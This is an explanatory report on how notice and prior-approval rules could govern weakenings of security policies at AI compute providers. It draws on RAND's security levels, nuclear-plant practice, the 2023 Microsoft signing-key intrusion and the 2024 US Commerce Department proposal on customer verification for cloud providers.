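# Notice and approval rules for changes to security policies at AI compute providers

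## Compute providers and the security policies they set

A compute provider is a company that runs data centers filled with AI chips and rents the chips to others or uses them itself. AI developers train and run their most capable models on clusters of these chips, the largest of which hold hundreds of thousands. Each provider writes its own security policies, which set who may log in to its machines, who may enter its buildings and which customers it will serve. Laws and contracts dictate some of these rules, but a provider can usually change the rest at any time without telling anyone.

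Notice and approval rules would limit a compute provider's freedom to change its security policies. Under a notice rule, the provider must tell an authority, its customers or the public about a change. Under a prior-approval rule, an authority must agree to the change before it takes effect. Both kinds of rule matter most for a weakening, meaning a change that makes the policy, or the practice under it, less protective. Most of the practical experience with such rules comes from nuclear security and from cloud services sold to the US government. Nobody wrote those rules with AI chips in mind, and much of the debate is about how well they carry over.

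### Who runs the chips

The best-known providers are the large general-purpose clouds, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which rent out AI chips alongside ordinary computing and storage. Specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave focus on renting out the chips. Other companies build clusters mainly for their own use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives Meta as an example and counts such companies as compute providers, because an AI developer could otherwise escape any rule by calling its usage internal. It excludes services that sell only access to a finished model. The credit-rating firm Moody's, cited in a CyberScoop op-ed, lists companies of all three types among the six largest US cloud providers (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave), whose data center investments approached $400 billion in a single year.

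Colocation companies lease out floor space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own chips. Resellers buy chip time from a cloud and sell it under their own name, sometimes without running any hardware. Neither is quite a compute provider, but a colocation company may employ the site's guards, and a reseller may be the only company that knows who the final customer is.

The security of one rack of chips can depend on several companies. Suppose a startup trains a model on computing time bought from a reseller, the reseller rents from a specialist cloud, and the cloud leases its data hall from a landlord. The landlord controls the fence, the cameras and the front door. The cloud controls the lock on the rack, the firmware (the built-in software that starts the hardware) and the barriers between customers' work. If anyone checks the startup's identity, it is the reseller. The startup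 decides which of its own employees can open the model files.

Heim and colleagues describe the usual split between provider and customer in much the same way. The provider is responsible for the premises, hardware and network, and the customer for its own data, staff training and access permissions. Poor practice by the customer can make the provider's protections useless. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists weaknesses where responsibility for defense is spread across several vendors and providers as some of the most urgent to fix. The split also complicates any duty to report changes. If the landlord in the example drops its night guards, the startup's model is less safe even though the cloud provider's written policy has not changed.

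### What the policies cover

Security policies fall into three families, and each consists of controls, meaning single protective measures such as a locked cage or an identity check.

Cybersecurity policies start with administrator access. Administrators can reach the machines underneath every customer's work, so a careful policy limits how many people have that access, makes them log in with a physical security key and perhaps requires a colleague's approval. Other rules cover key rotation, the regular replacement of cryptographic keys, which limits what a stolen key can open and for how long. Logging rules determine which actions are recorded and how long the company keeps the records. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups system configuration, identity management, monitoring and logging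 in what it calls the management zone. That grouping makes sense for running a data center, but it also means that someone with enough power over the zone could weaken a control and keep the change out of the logs.

Physical security policies cover entry to the building, guarding and the disposal of old hardware. Entry controls range from badges to double doors that admit one person at a time. Guards may only staff fixed posts, or they may also search the halls for intruders and unfamiliar devices. A discarded drive can still hold a customer's data, so the policy has to specify who wipes or shreds it and whether they do so before it leaves the site.

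Customer verification, also called know-your-customer or KYC, means checking who a customer is, who owns it and whether the provider may serve it. Identity checks confirm that the company opening the account exists. Beneficial ownership checks identify the people who ultimately own or control that company, since a barred buyer can set up a shell company that is not itself barred. Reseller rules determine whether a company that resells chip time must run the same checks and report the results to the provider. Without that requirement, the provider may not know who is using its chips.

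### From written policy to actual setting

Companies usually use the term "security policy" for the top of four layers. The example below shows roughly how the layers are arranged, though job titles and sign-off rules differ between companies. It uses key rotation, with an invented interval of 90 days.

| Layer | Example | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A rule that the company replaces its encryption keys regularly | The head of security, sometimes with the board or the lawyers |
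| Technical standard | A 90-day limit, with keys held in dedicated hardware | The security engineering team |
| Procedure | The steps staff follow to replace a key, and what they do if it fails | The manager of the team that runs the key system |
| Configuration | The timer in the software, on each system | An engineer, or an automated tool, with administrator rights |

More people can change the items lower in the table, and fewer people are likely to hear of a change. An engineer who sets the timer to 900 days during an outage and forgets to set it back weakens protection without changing any document. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, lists faulty configuration and faulty implementation of security policy among the ways attackers get around a defense. Its suggested remedies include frequently comparing running systems with a reference copy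 of the approved configuration (a "gold image") and enforcing policies through code rather than relying on staff to follow them manually.

Enforcing a security policy through code makes machines follow it much more closely, but it also gives anyone who can edit the code considerable power over the policy. A duty to report only changes to the top-level policy would miss these edits, while requiring a report for every configuration change would send the authority too many trivial notices.

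### What is at stake

RAND's main concern was the theft of model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its maker's restrictions or monitoring. A thief also avoids the cost of training, which is far higher than the cost of using the stolen model. RAND cited estimates, now dated, of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a trained model.

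RAND counted 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. It found that heavy spending against one category does not make up for gaps in another. A provider that cuts its guards and buys a better firewall may therefore not be as secure as before, because the two measures block different attackers.

Attackers can sabotage AI systems without stealing any files. IAPS warns that hostile states may try to disrupt AI systems on which armies, industry or critical infrastructure depend. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) similarly says that data centers become more valuable targets for physical attack as federal agencies and infrastructure operators come to rely on AI for daily decisions and emergency management. Guo and Tomlinson add that one failed machine can halt a training run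 of several weeks, and that an attack on power or cooling can shut down service. Weak rules for protecting the cooling plant may therefore expose a provider to sabotage as much as weak password rules do.

The remaining risk is that a provider accepts a customer it should refuse. The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but Egan and Heim (2023) pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that, under the rules at the time, a company that could not buy the chips could still rent them through the cloud. US cloud providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity first. A provider that relaxes its checks on owners or resellers can let in such a customer without any breach of its computers or buildings.

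### How much security is enough

Calling a policy weaker requires a scale of strength, and the most widely used one for AI is RAND's. Its 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, defined five cumulative security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that a system should be able to stop. The table lists a small selection of the measures.

| Level | Attackers | A digital measure | A physical measure |
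|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with more than a password | The ordinary protection of a commercial cloud's data center |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Logs of all sensitive interactions | Guards, and a record of visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access | Frequent sweeps for intruders and routine sweeps for devices |
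| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | No personal devices near the machines that store weights |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weight storage on a completely isolated network | Supervision of everyone who enters |

RAND wrote these benchmarks for AI developers, though whoever runs the building controls many of the physical measures. RAND also warned that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply on SL4 and SL5. Some held that the SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A regulator could probably establish that a provider had slipped from SL2 to SL1, but experts would dispute a claimed slip from SL5 to SL4. The levels also concern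 the theft of weights, so they are a poor guide to sabotage and no guide to customer verification.

No single document has replaced the 2024 levels, but several build on them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft published in March, turns the top level into detailed requirements, written as additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. It covers sabotage and insiders as well as theft. It adapts its building rules from those for US intelligence facilities so that the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves the facility, which means that even at the strictest level, the company would decide whether its own building is secure enough.

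RAND has continued to use the scale. Its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the scale to research ideas, which a person can give away in a short conversation. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents an SL5 design that RAND says builders could implement now with proven technology. The design is for purpose-built facilities that protect models after training, so it does not settle whether an ordinary commercial data center could reach SL5.

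Official standards are emerging piecemeal. At a workshop NIST (2026) held in July, a RAND speaker presented an "SL3 Standard" and a speaker from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation presented a framework for an AI data center security standard. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, published the same month and open for comment until late September, covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power systems, supply chains and personnel to other work. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that the European standards body ETSI has published requirements for platforms that host AI applications. Rules copied from ordinary data centers may not fully suit AI clusters. The Foundation for American Innovation cautions that monitoring methods that work in corporate IT may fail at the clusters' data speeds. For now, a provider's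 own policy is often the most detailed statement of how it protects its chips.

### Why providers might owe the public anything

Providers have strong commercial reasons to protect their customers, as Heim and colleagues acknowledge, and the large ones already spend heavily on doing so. IAPS argues that a private firm will probably still spend too little on preventing breaches, because part of the harm falls on national security and on other companies. If that is right, a provider can save money by weakening a control while others carry most of the added risk.

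In an early proposal to address this sort of concern, Egan and Heim called for the US government to require compute providers to verify customers who use more than a set amount of computing power, keep records on them and report those who match a high-risk profile. They modeled this on banking, where such checks have been routine for years. They preferred it to a ban on cloud access for Chinese companies, which they thought would cost US firms business and push those customers toward other suppliers. Renting out chips also lets a provider cut off access at any moment, which is impossible once the chips have been shipped to a customer. A US rule proposed in 2024 took up part of the idea by calling for a written Customer Identification Program for foreign customers.

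Heim and colleagues proposed a broader set of four roles for compute providers. As a securer, the provider protects models and data from theft and sabotage. As a record keeper, it retains basic information on who used how much computing power, which helps investigators after an incident. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and whether their work matches what they have declared. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off customers who break the rules. They compare these roles with those of airlines, which must maintain security plans, check passengers' identities and refuse boarding in certain cases.

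They wrote that current tools make it easy to keep records and close accounts, but that the usual security measures would probably not stop a persistent, well-funded attacker. They also noted that a provider cannot check the details of a customer's training data without looking at code or data that the customer may want to keep private. They worried that strict rules in one country would drive AI work to another, and they offered the four roles as a basis for debate rather than a finished policy. Still, the law already imposes security requirements on data centers for health and defense data, and their comparison with those cases makes it hard to treat a provider's security policy as purely its own affair.

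All four roles last as long as the provider has customers, but the usual evidence that the provider performs them goes out of date. Guo and Tomlinson observe that traditional audits rely on "point-in-time snapshots". They were writing about models and data that change constantly, but policies change too. Some audits cover several months instead of a single day, but they still cover only the past. If an auditor confirms in March that every administrator login needs a second person's approval, the provider can drop that requirement in April and keep the certificate on its website until the next audit. This leaves open the question of what governs policy changes between audits.

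## What counts as weakening a security policy

Any rule about weakening security policies has to define "weaken", and there are two main definitions. Under the control-by-control definition, a change weakens a policy if it drops or loosens any control the policy requires. Under the overall-effectiveness definition, a change weakens a policy if it makes a specified attacker more likely to succeed. A change can meet one definition but not the other. For example, a company that replaces passwords with physical security keys drops its rules on password length. That weakens the policy under the control-by-control definition, even though most attackers would find the new system harder to break into.

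### Comparing controls and comparing outcomes

The control-by-control definition is simple enough for software to apply to some policies. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers customers a tool for checking access policies, the files that set out who may do what in a customer's account. According to AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the tool compares an edited policy with the existing version and highlights any statement that grants new access. An AWS walkthrough for programmers starts from a policy that lets users start and stop virtual machines only under a certain condition. Deleting that condition would widen access without changing the list of permitted actions.

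This kind of comparison doesn't require guessing who might attack or how. It works less well on a rule such as "guards patrol regularly". It also treats harmless and dangerous edits alike, since permission to read the cafeteria menu and permission to copy model weights both count as new access.

US law on nuclear power plants judges security more by its overall effectiveness. Federal regulations (eCFR) require plants to be able at all times to detect, assess, intercept and neutralize attackers up to the "design basis threat", the official description of the attackers plants must be ready for. US nuclear regulators also judge changes to a plant's security plan by whether they make the plan less effective. FedRAMP, the US program that approves cloud services for government use, instead sorts changes into classes.

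Judging a policy by its overall effectiveness lets a plant rearrange its defenses. In simulations for *A Dynamic Risk Framework for the Optimization of Physical Security Posture*, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory found that a plant could optimize its number of armed responders while keeping the same level of protection. If a plant used such a result to employ fewer responders, it would weaken its policy if each control is judged separately, but not if the policy is judged as a whole.

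To judge whether a change weakens a security policy, a compute provider would first need to know which attacker to assume, because a change that makes no difference to an amateur may be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. RAND's five security levels offer a list of attackers to choose from.

Suppose a guarded entrance stops an intruder with probability 0.6, and a locked cage around the racks independently stops an intruder with probability 0.5. An intruder gets past both with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so together they stop 80% of attempts. If the provider replaces the cage with a cheaper one that stops an intruder with probability 0.4, the chance of getting past both rises to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the two layers stop only 76% of attempts.

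This is a weakening under both definitions. The definitions give different results if the provider improves the entrance at the same time so that it stops 70% of intruders. The two layers together would then stop 82%, which is more than before, but the cage control would still be looser.

### Layers that fail together

The 80% figure is right only if the two layers fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, warn that claims of independence are hard to justify and rarely correct. They give this equation for two layers, A and B:

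$$P(\text{both miss}) = Q_A Q_B + \mathrm{cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Here $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the average probabilities that each layer misses an attack, and $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the probabilities that each misses one particular kind of attack. The covariance term is positive if attacks that are hard for one layer to stop also tend to be hard for the other, and the layers together then miss more attacks than multiplying $Q_A$ by $Q_B$ suggests. If each layer is strong where the other is weak, the term is negative and they miss fewer.

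This effect can reverse the judgment of whether a change weakens security. Suppose half of all intruders are outsiders and half are employees. The entrance and the cage have the same average miss rates as before (40% and 50%), but both are much worse at stopping employees, who have badges and know the building. The provider replaces the cage with a system that flags unusual movements by staff. The new system misses 60% of intruders on average, more than the cage did, but is fairly good at catching employees.

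| Intruder | Entrance misses | Cage misses | New system misses | Both miss, with cage | Both miss, with new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Employee | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

With the cage, the site stops 71% of intruders, not 80%. With the new system it stops 85%, even though the new system is worse than the cage on its own. Littlewood and Strigini similarly note that the two best intrusion-detection programs are not necessarily the best pair. But the change also raises an outsider's chance of success from 2% to 9%, so it is a weakening if the specified attacker is an outsider.

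A regulator who knew only the average miss rates could not tell which pair stops more intruders, because both the old pair and the new pair could stop anything from 60% to 100% of them, depending on how much the failures within each pair overlap. *The impact of diversity upon common cause failures* gives an engineering example of how large the error from assuming independent failures can be. It cites a system that needs two of its three components to work and must fail less than once in a thousand times. If failures were independent, each component could fail 18 times in a thousand, but with a realistic allowance for shared failures, the limit was 5 in a thousand.

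The probabilities themselves are often guesses. Littlewood and Strigini accept that past data may be almost no help in estimating the chance of one-off attacks by hostile governments, the attacks that worry people most about AI data centers. They still favor using probabilities, because explicit numbers let outsiders examine an expert's assumptions, and because one design may be more secure than another across a wide range of guesses. The same standard seems reasonable for a provider, whose claim that a change is safe is more convincing if it holds even under pessimistic assumptions about how the layers overlap.

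### The choice of baseline

Both definitions need a baseline to compare the new policy with. The baseline could be the previous policy, a plan that an authority approved earlier, or the legal minimum. Suppose a provider keeps login records for 24 months, its approved plan requires 12, and the law requires 6. A cut to 18 months would make the policy weaker than before but still stricter than the plan. A cut to 9 months would fall short of the plan but still meet the legal minimum. Only a cut to less than 6 months would be a weakening under all three baselines.

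Using the previous policy as the baseline catches the most changes, but it can discourage improvement. A provider that tries a strict new rule would have to report going back to the old one, so it may choose not to try the rule or not to write it down. Using an approved plan as the baseline lets providers experiment with rules stricter than the plan requires, but it works only where an authority has approved a plan and keeps it up to date. If the baseline is the legal minimum, a change counts as weakening only if it breaks the law, so no change counts where the law sets no requirement.

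Software for comparing policies can use more than one of these as a baseline. According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, customers can test an edited policy against a reference policy, such as the existing version. A provider could also use an approved plan as the reference, at least for the parts it can write as code.

### Compensating measures

A compensating measure is a new control meant to make up for one that a company removes or reduces. It can cancel out a weakening under the overall-effectiveness definition. Under a strict control-by-control definition, the change still counts as a weakening, though the company might cite the new control to justify it.

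Nuclear plants routinely rely on such measures because their equipment breaks. In *Methodology for Risk Informed Assessment of Physical Security Compensatory Measures*, Yadav (2026) estimates that fences, cameras, sensors and similar equipment at a single facility spend more than 2,000 hours a year degraded or out of order. Plants have traditionally posted guards as soon as equipment fails, which takes a lot of labor. Some now first try to assess how much the failure matters, but Yadav considers their methods subjective.

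Yadav proposes simulating attacks on the plant with and without the failure. The plant would then compensate immediately, within 36 hours or within 72 hours, depending on how effective its security was before the failure and how far that effectiveness fell, with thresholds at drops of 5% and 10%. The worked example uses a hypothetical plant with 12 perimeter sectors and seven attack scenarios, and a pilot with data from a real plant is still to come. No regulator has adopted the method, but it shows what evidence a provider would need to support a claim that new cameras make up for fewer guards.

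A provider should not get credit for a compensating measure simply because it has hired someone, since adding people does not always add security. Scott Sagan argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards at nuclear sites may produce less security. An extra guard may be corrupt, guards may leave the work to each other, and managers may take more risks because they feel well protected. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed with Sagan that it is wrong to assume guards have no effect on each other's performance.

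Temporary measures can also become permanent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes compensatory measures for fire protection as interim steps until permanent repairs are complete. Two campaign groups petitioned in 2017 for binding conditions on the use of such measures, including fire watches and surveillance cameras, but the agency denied the petition in *Fire Protection Compensatory Measures*. If a compute provider posts a guard at a broken door and never repairs the door, the guard becomes a permanent substitute. Anyone judging the substitution would need to know how long it is supposed to last.

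### Small cuts that add up

A reporting threshold spares the authority from trivial notices, but a provider can stay under it indefinitely. Suppose a data center has a 0.90 chance of detecting an intruder, and it must report any change that cuts this chance by 10% or more of its current value. It makes five changes, each of which cuts the chance by 5%:

$$0.90 \times 0.95^5 \approx 0.70$$

The provider has reported nothing, but an intruder's chance of going unnoticed has tripled, from 10% to 30%.

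The obvious remedy is to measure every change from a fixed starting point instead of from the previous policy. After two cuts the total loss is 9.75%, just under the threshold. The third brings it to about 14%, and the provider has to report. The starting point needs occasional updating, but if the provider can reset it after each small change, small cuts can again add up without being reported.

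The choice of what to measure matters nearly as much. The first cut lowers the chance of detection from 0.90 to 0.855, a 5% loss, and raises the chance of a miss from 0.10 to 0.145, a 45% increase. A 10% threshold applied to misses would have required a report straight away.

Reductions in security can add up across departments as well as over time. The network team might relax a firewall rule because the company monitors every login, while the identity team reduces that monitoring because the firewall is strict. Each team's reasoning holds as long as the other team changes nothing. Someone has to assess the two changes together, and in a large company it may be unclear whose job that is.

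### Weakening without a change of text

Like wrong settings on a machine, overuse of an exception can weaken protection while the policy stays the same. A rule that two people must approve administrator access except in emergencies is largely intact if staff use the exception for one login in a hundred, but it loses much of its force if they use it for one in three. Unfilled posts have a similar effect, for instance when a policy requires six guards on each shift but only four turn up. Enforcement can also lapse, as when managers stop checking whether former employees still have working passwords.

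An authority would have to look at practice, such as the rate of exceptions or the number of guards on duty, to detect these changes. The written policy is a better baseline than last year's practice, which would lower the standard each year that security got worse. But using the written policy favors providers with vague policies, since one that promises "adequate staffing" can leave many posts empty before it clearly violates its policy.

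Cases where the threat grows but the policy stays the same are harder to classify. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) describes attackers using advanced AI models to find software flaws and link them into attacks faster than they could by hand. Microsoft sells security products, so it benefits if people believe this, but if it is right, a policy unchanged since 2024 will stop fewer attacks than it did then.

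If attackers improve while every control stays the same, the control-by-control definition does not apply. Under the overall-effectiveness definition, whether the policy has weakened depends on whether the specified attacker stays the same or is updated as real attackers improve. US nuclear plants faced this problem after September 2001. They had not reduced their protections, but the design basis threat, the official attacker they had to defend against, had become more dangerous. According to McCrory, Osborn and colleagues, in *The Risk-Informed Activities in the Physical Security Pathway*, this threat changed significantly, and physical security at the plants changed with it.

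It would be odd to penalize a provider for failing to report a change it never made. Regularly updating the specified attacker and then carrying out a new assessment addresses a growing threat more directly than requiring providers to report weakenings.

### Microsoft's signing keys

In 2021 Microsoft stopped replacing one set of its security keys, and in 2023 hackers used an old key from that set to read the email of senior US officials. The main public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents. The case involved email rather than AI chips, but any large cloud provider could face the same kind of decision.

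When someone logs in, Microsoft's systems issue a token that its other services accept as proof of identity. A signing key marks the token as genuine, so anyone who steals the key can forge tokens for other people's accounts. Microsoft had one set of keys for consumers and another for businesses and governments. It had automated the replacement of the business and government keys and meant to do the same for the consumer keys, but staff still replaced those infrequently and by hand.

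After a major outage linked to the manual process, Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old and did not create one. One key dated from 2016. Microsoft had intended to retire it in March 2021 but had difficulties with work on the key systems, and it stayed in service.

By May 2023 a hacking group that the Board linked to China had the key. It should have worked only on consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open business and government mailboxes too. At customers' request, Microsoft had set up a shared service that listed the valid keys for both kinds of account, but it had not properly updated the software that had to tell the keys apart. The hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, and they downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department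 noticed the intrusion first, using logs that came only with a more expensive license.

If each control is judged separately, the halt to key replacement was clearly a weakening, because a protective measure stopped. That judgment depends on counting changes in practice as well as changes to the written policy. If a company's written policy sets no interval for replacing keys, the company can end an infrequent manual replacement process without changing the policy's text.

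An assessment of overall effectiveness in 2021 might well have missed the weakening, because the halt did not make the keys less safe immediately. The danger grew as they aged. Suppose, for illustration, that a given key has a 1% chance of being stolen unnoticed each month. If the company replaces the key every year, the chance that a thief holds a working copy never exceeds about 11%. After seven years without a replacement, it is about 57%. An assessor who looked only a few weeks ahead would have seen almost no effect. The assessor would probably also have assumed that a consumer key opened only consumer mail, and might have counted the lower risk of outages as a benefit.

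The flaw that opened government mailboxes poses the reverse problem, because it greatly reduced overall effectiveness although nobody had decided to drop a control. Microsoft introduced the flaw while adding a feature and did not know about it, so the company could not have reported it under any definition of weakening.

Whether the halt counts as a weakening also depends on the baseline. It was a weakening compared with Microsoft's earlier practice, but it may not have been one compared with the legal minimum, because the Cyber Safety Review Board found that US government cybersecurity rules did not consistently require sound key management. Other large providers exceeded the rules. Google, for example, had automated key replacement where it could.

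The Board found that the 2016 key was still valid in 2023 because Microsoft had stopped replacing keys manually, had not finished automating the process and had no alerts for old keys. An alert would have been an obvious compensating measure in 2021, and someone might have suggested one if Microsoft had been required to justify stopping manual replacement. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), the company has since moved its signing keys into more secure hardware and software and now replaces the keys automatically.

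Nobody has established how the hackers got the key. Microsoft first thought it had leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails, but the Board found no evidence of this. In a correction to its account, Microsoft (2023) acknowledged that its procedures had not prohibited staff from moving crash dumps out of the secure environment, though they now do. If the key did leak that way, a rule against weakening controls would not have prevented it, because Microsoft did not yet have a control against moving crash dumps.

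### Four changes at a compute provider

Some changes at compute providers fit the definitions less clearly than stopping key replacement does. In customer verification, for example, the "attacker" is a barred buyer posing as an ordinary customer.

Suppose a cloud provider stops checking the identity of customers who come through resellers and relies on the resellers' checks instead. The provider has dropped a control if its policy required it to check each customer itself, but not if the policy required only that someone do so. The change could improve security, since the reseller deals with the customer directly, but a barred buyer can look for the least careful reseller. If nine resellers each catch 90% of barred buyers and the tenth catches 20%, the average catch rate is 83%, but a buyer who knows which reseller to approach gets through 80% of the time. The provider should therefore judge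 the change by how well the least careful reseller checks customers.

A provider loosens a control if it starts checks at $50,000 of monthly spending instead of $10,000. A barred buyer who wants $1 million of computing a month could then avoid the checks by splitting the order among 20 accounts instead of 100, although a system that spots linked accounts might make up for the difference. The effect of a threshold also depends on prices. If the price of computing halves, a fixed $10,000 threshold lets through twice as much unchecked computing, even though the policy's text hasn't changed. If prices have risen fivefold, raising the threshold to $50,000 only keeps pace with them. A threshold set in computing power would avoid this problem, but it would have to allow for better chips.

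Letting remote contractors administer clusters may not change any written control. The contractors might use the same physical security keys as employees and need the same approvals. A tool like the one from AWS would still flag the new access, and it should, because each additional administrator is another person an attacker could bribe or trick. If each has an independent 0.5% chance per year of giving an attacker access, the combined risk is about 10% a year with 20 administrators and 26% with 60. The risks may not be independent, though. If all the contractors work for one firm and log in through its network, a single break-in at the firm could expose them all. But contractors in other time zones may be able to respond to an attack that begins at night, when a small in-house team is asleep.

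Replacing guards with cameras removes one control and adds another, so whether it weakens security depends on what the guards did. The nuclear rule's list of tasks is useful here, though it wasn't written for data centers. Cameras can detect an intruder and help staff assess the threat, but they cannot intercept anyone, search a bag, or look behind a rack for a planted device. Cameras inside the data hall may protect better against a dishonest employee with a valid badge than a guard at the gate who lets the employee through. Against an armed team, police response time matters most. If the police need 20 minutes and the intruders can remove a server in 10, the police will arrive too late to stop the theft, however good the cameras are.

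## Notice: telling an authority or customers about a change

Under a notice rule, a compute provider still decides whether to change its security policy. The rule's effect depends on when the notice arrives, who receives it and how much detail it contains. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers report important changes to their customer verification after making them. FedRAMP's 2026 rules instead require the US government's cloud providers to announce their largest changes six weeks before starting them.

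### Before or after the change

Suppose a provider decides to stop requiring administrators to get a colleague's approval before logging in to an AI cluster. If it tells customers 30 days in advance, a company training a model there can ask why, move its most sensitive files or leave before the change takes effect. If it tells them ten days afterwards, the company has the same options, but an intruder could exploit the weaker protection during those ten days and until the company acts.

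Advance notice helps only if it leaves enough time to act. A customer can move a few files in a day, but moving a large training run could take months because other providers may not have thousands of chips free. A customer with a run that large has time in 30 days to complain or add some protection of its own, but probably not to leave.

Notice after a change suits urgent work better than notice before it. A provider that finds attackers using a flaw in its login system shouldn't have to wait a month before shutting down part of that system. Later notice can also include test results and describe what the provider did, which may differ from what it planned. It can still limit the damage if a change weakens security. For example, an authority that learns in April that a provider stopped requiring two-person approval in March can ask for the March login records, if the provider kept them,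 and look for intruders.

### Authority, customers or the public

An authority that receives notices from many providers can see patterns that no single customer can, such as three providers handing cluster administration to the same contractor. It might also have intelligence about an attack that a provider's change would make easier, and it may have legal powers to inspect or to order a fix. But an authority with too few experts may file the notices without reading them.

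Customers know what they keep on the provider's machines, so they can judge better than an official how much a change matters to them. They can also leave, but a startup in the middle of a training run has little bargaining power, and its leaving doesn't help the customers who stay. Customers have little reason to act on risks that fall mainly on other people, such as the misuse of a stolen model.

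In the earlier example of a chain running from landlord to cloud to reseller to startup, a duty to notify "customers" would require the landlord to tell only the cloud that the night guards were gone. The startup would find out only if the cloud and the reseller both passed the message on.

Public notice reaches the startup directly, along with researchers, journalists and investors who can compare providers, but it also reaches attackers. It puts reputational pressure on a provider even where no authority has the power to act.

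### What a notice should contain

If a notice rule doesn't specify what a notice must contain, a provider could comply by writing only "We have updated our access policy." A reader needs at least the old and new wording and a list of the affected systems to judge whether a change weakens security under the control-by-control definition. Under the overall-effectiveness definition, the reader also needs the provider's assessment of the change, including the attacker the provider assumed. If the provider relies on a compensating measure, the notice should describe the measure and give its end date.

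It also helps to give a written reason for the change, partly because a good reason is hard to invent. If a provider stops replacing keys because the process caused an outage, for example, an engineer at the authority or at a large customer may know a safer solution. But every detail that helps the intended readers would also help a thief who obtained a copy of the notice.

### What attackers could learn

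Suppose a provider runs 20 data centers, and an intruder has a 10% chance of getting into whichever one they try. The provider then cuts the guards at one site, and the chance there rises to 40%. An intruder who doesn't know about the cut and picks a site at random succeeds 11.5% of the time. If a public notice reveals the cut, the intruder can go straight to the weak site and succeed 40% of the time. In this example, publishing the cut raises the risk far more than the cut alone does.

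Secrecy protects some controls better than others. Anyone can watch a gate and count the guards, and attackers constantly scan the internet for open network ports, so attackers may learn little from a notice about guards or ports. A change to internal login approvals is much harder to see from outside.

The usual answer is to keep notices confidential, which a provider can do by sending them only to an authority or only to customers who have agreed not to share them. Most government cloud providers that tried FedRAMP's notice system emailed their agency customers and put a copy in a secure online location. Keeping notices confidential is easier when the customers are federal agencies. A commercial cloud may accept anyone with a working credit card, so an intelligence service could rent one cheap machine to receive the notices.

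Confidential files can also leak, and an authority that collected detailed notices from every provider would hold a list of the industry's weak points. To reduce that risk, a provider could keep the details and send the authority only a short notice that, for example, its rules on administrator access have changed. Officials could then inspect the details at the provider's office.

Delaying publication works well for temporary changes. If a provider posts a guard at a broken door for three weeks, it can publish this after repairing the door, when the information is little use to an intruder. Delay doesn't work for a permanent reduction in security, because knowing about it would help an attacker as much next year as today. For permanent changes, a provider might publish only a yearly count, such as four reductions in physical security across all its sites. The public could then ask about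 the reductions without learning where they were made.

Notices about customer verification need particular care because barred buyers can exploit them without technical skill. For example, a notice might reveal that a provider now relies on its resellers' checks.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The Commerce proposal began as a response to hackers who rent US servers to hide their identities. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, trace it to an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, soon after the discovery that hackers linked to Russia had broken into US government networks. Work on the rule stalled early in the Biden administration, when the industry pushed back. It resumed with the added purpose of finding out which foreign customers were training powerful AI models on US clouds.

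The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would require US companies that rent out basic computing resources such as processing and storage, including resellers, to have a written Customer Identification Program (CIP) suited to their size and risks. The CIP would explain how the provider finds out whether a customer, or anyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it, is foreign. It would also explain how the provider checks foreign customers' identities, through documents or other means, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who they are.

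For checks that fail, the CIP would also state when the provider refuses to open an account, what a customer may do while checks continue, and when the provider closes the account. Providers would have to make sure that their foreign resellers had CIPs too.

Every year the provider would send the department a certification. The certification would describe the provider's tools for checking customers and detecting malicious activity, list its foreign resellers and give the number of foreign customers' accounts it could not verify. The provider would also attest that it had reviewed its CIP and updated it for new services and threats.

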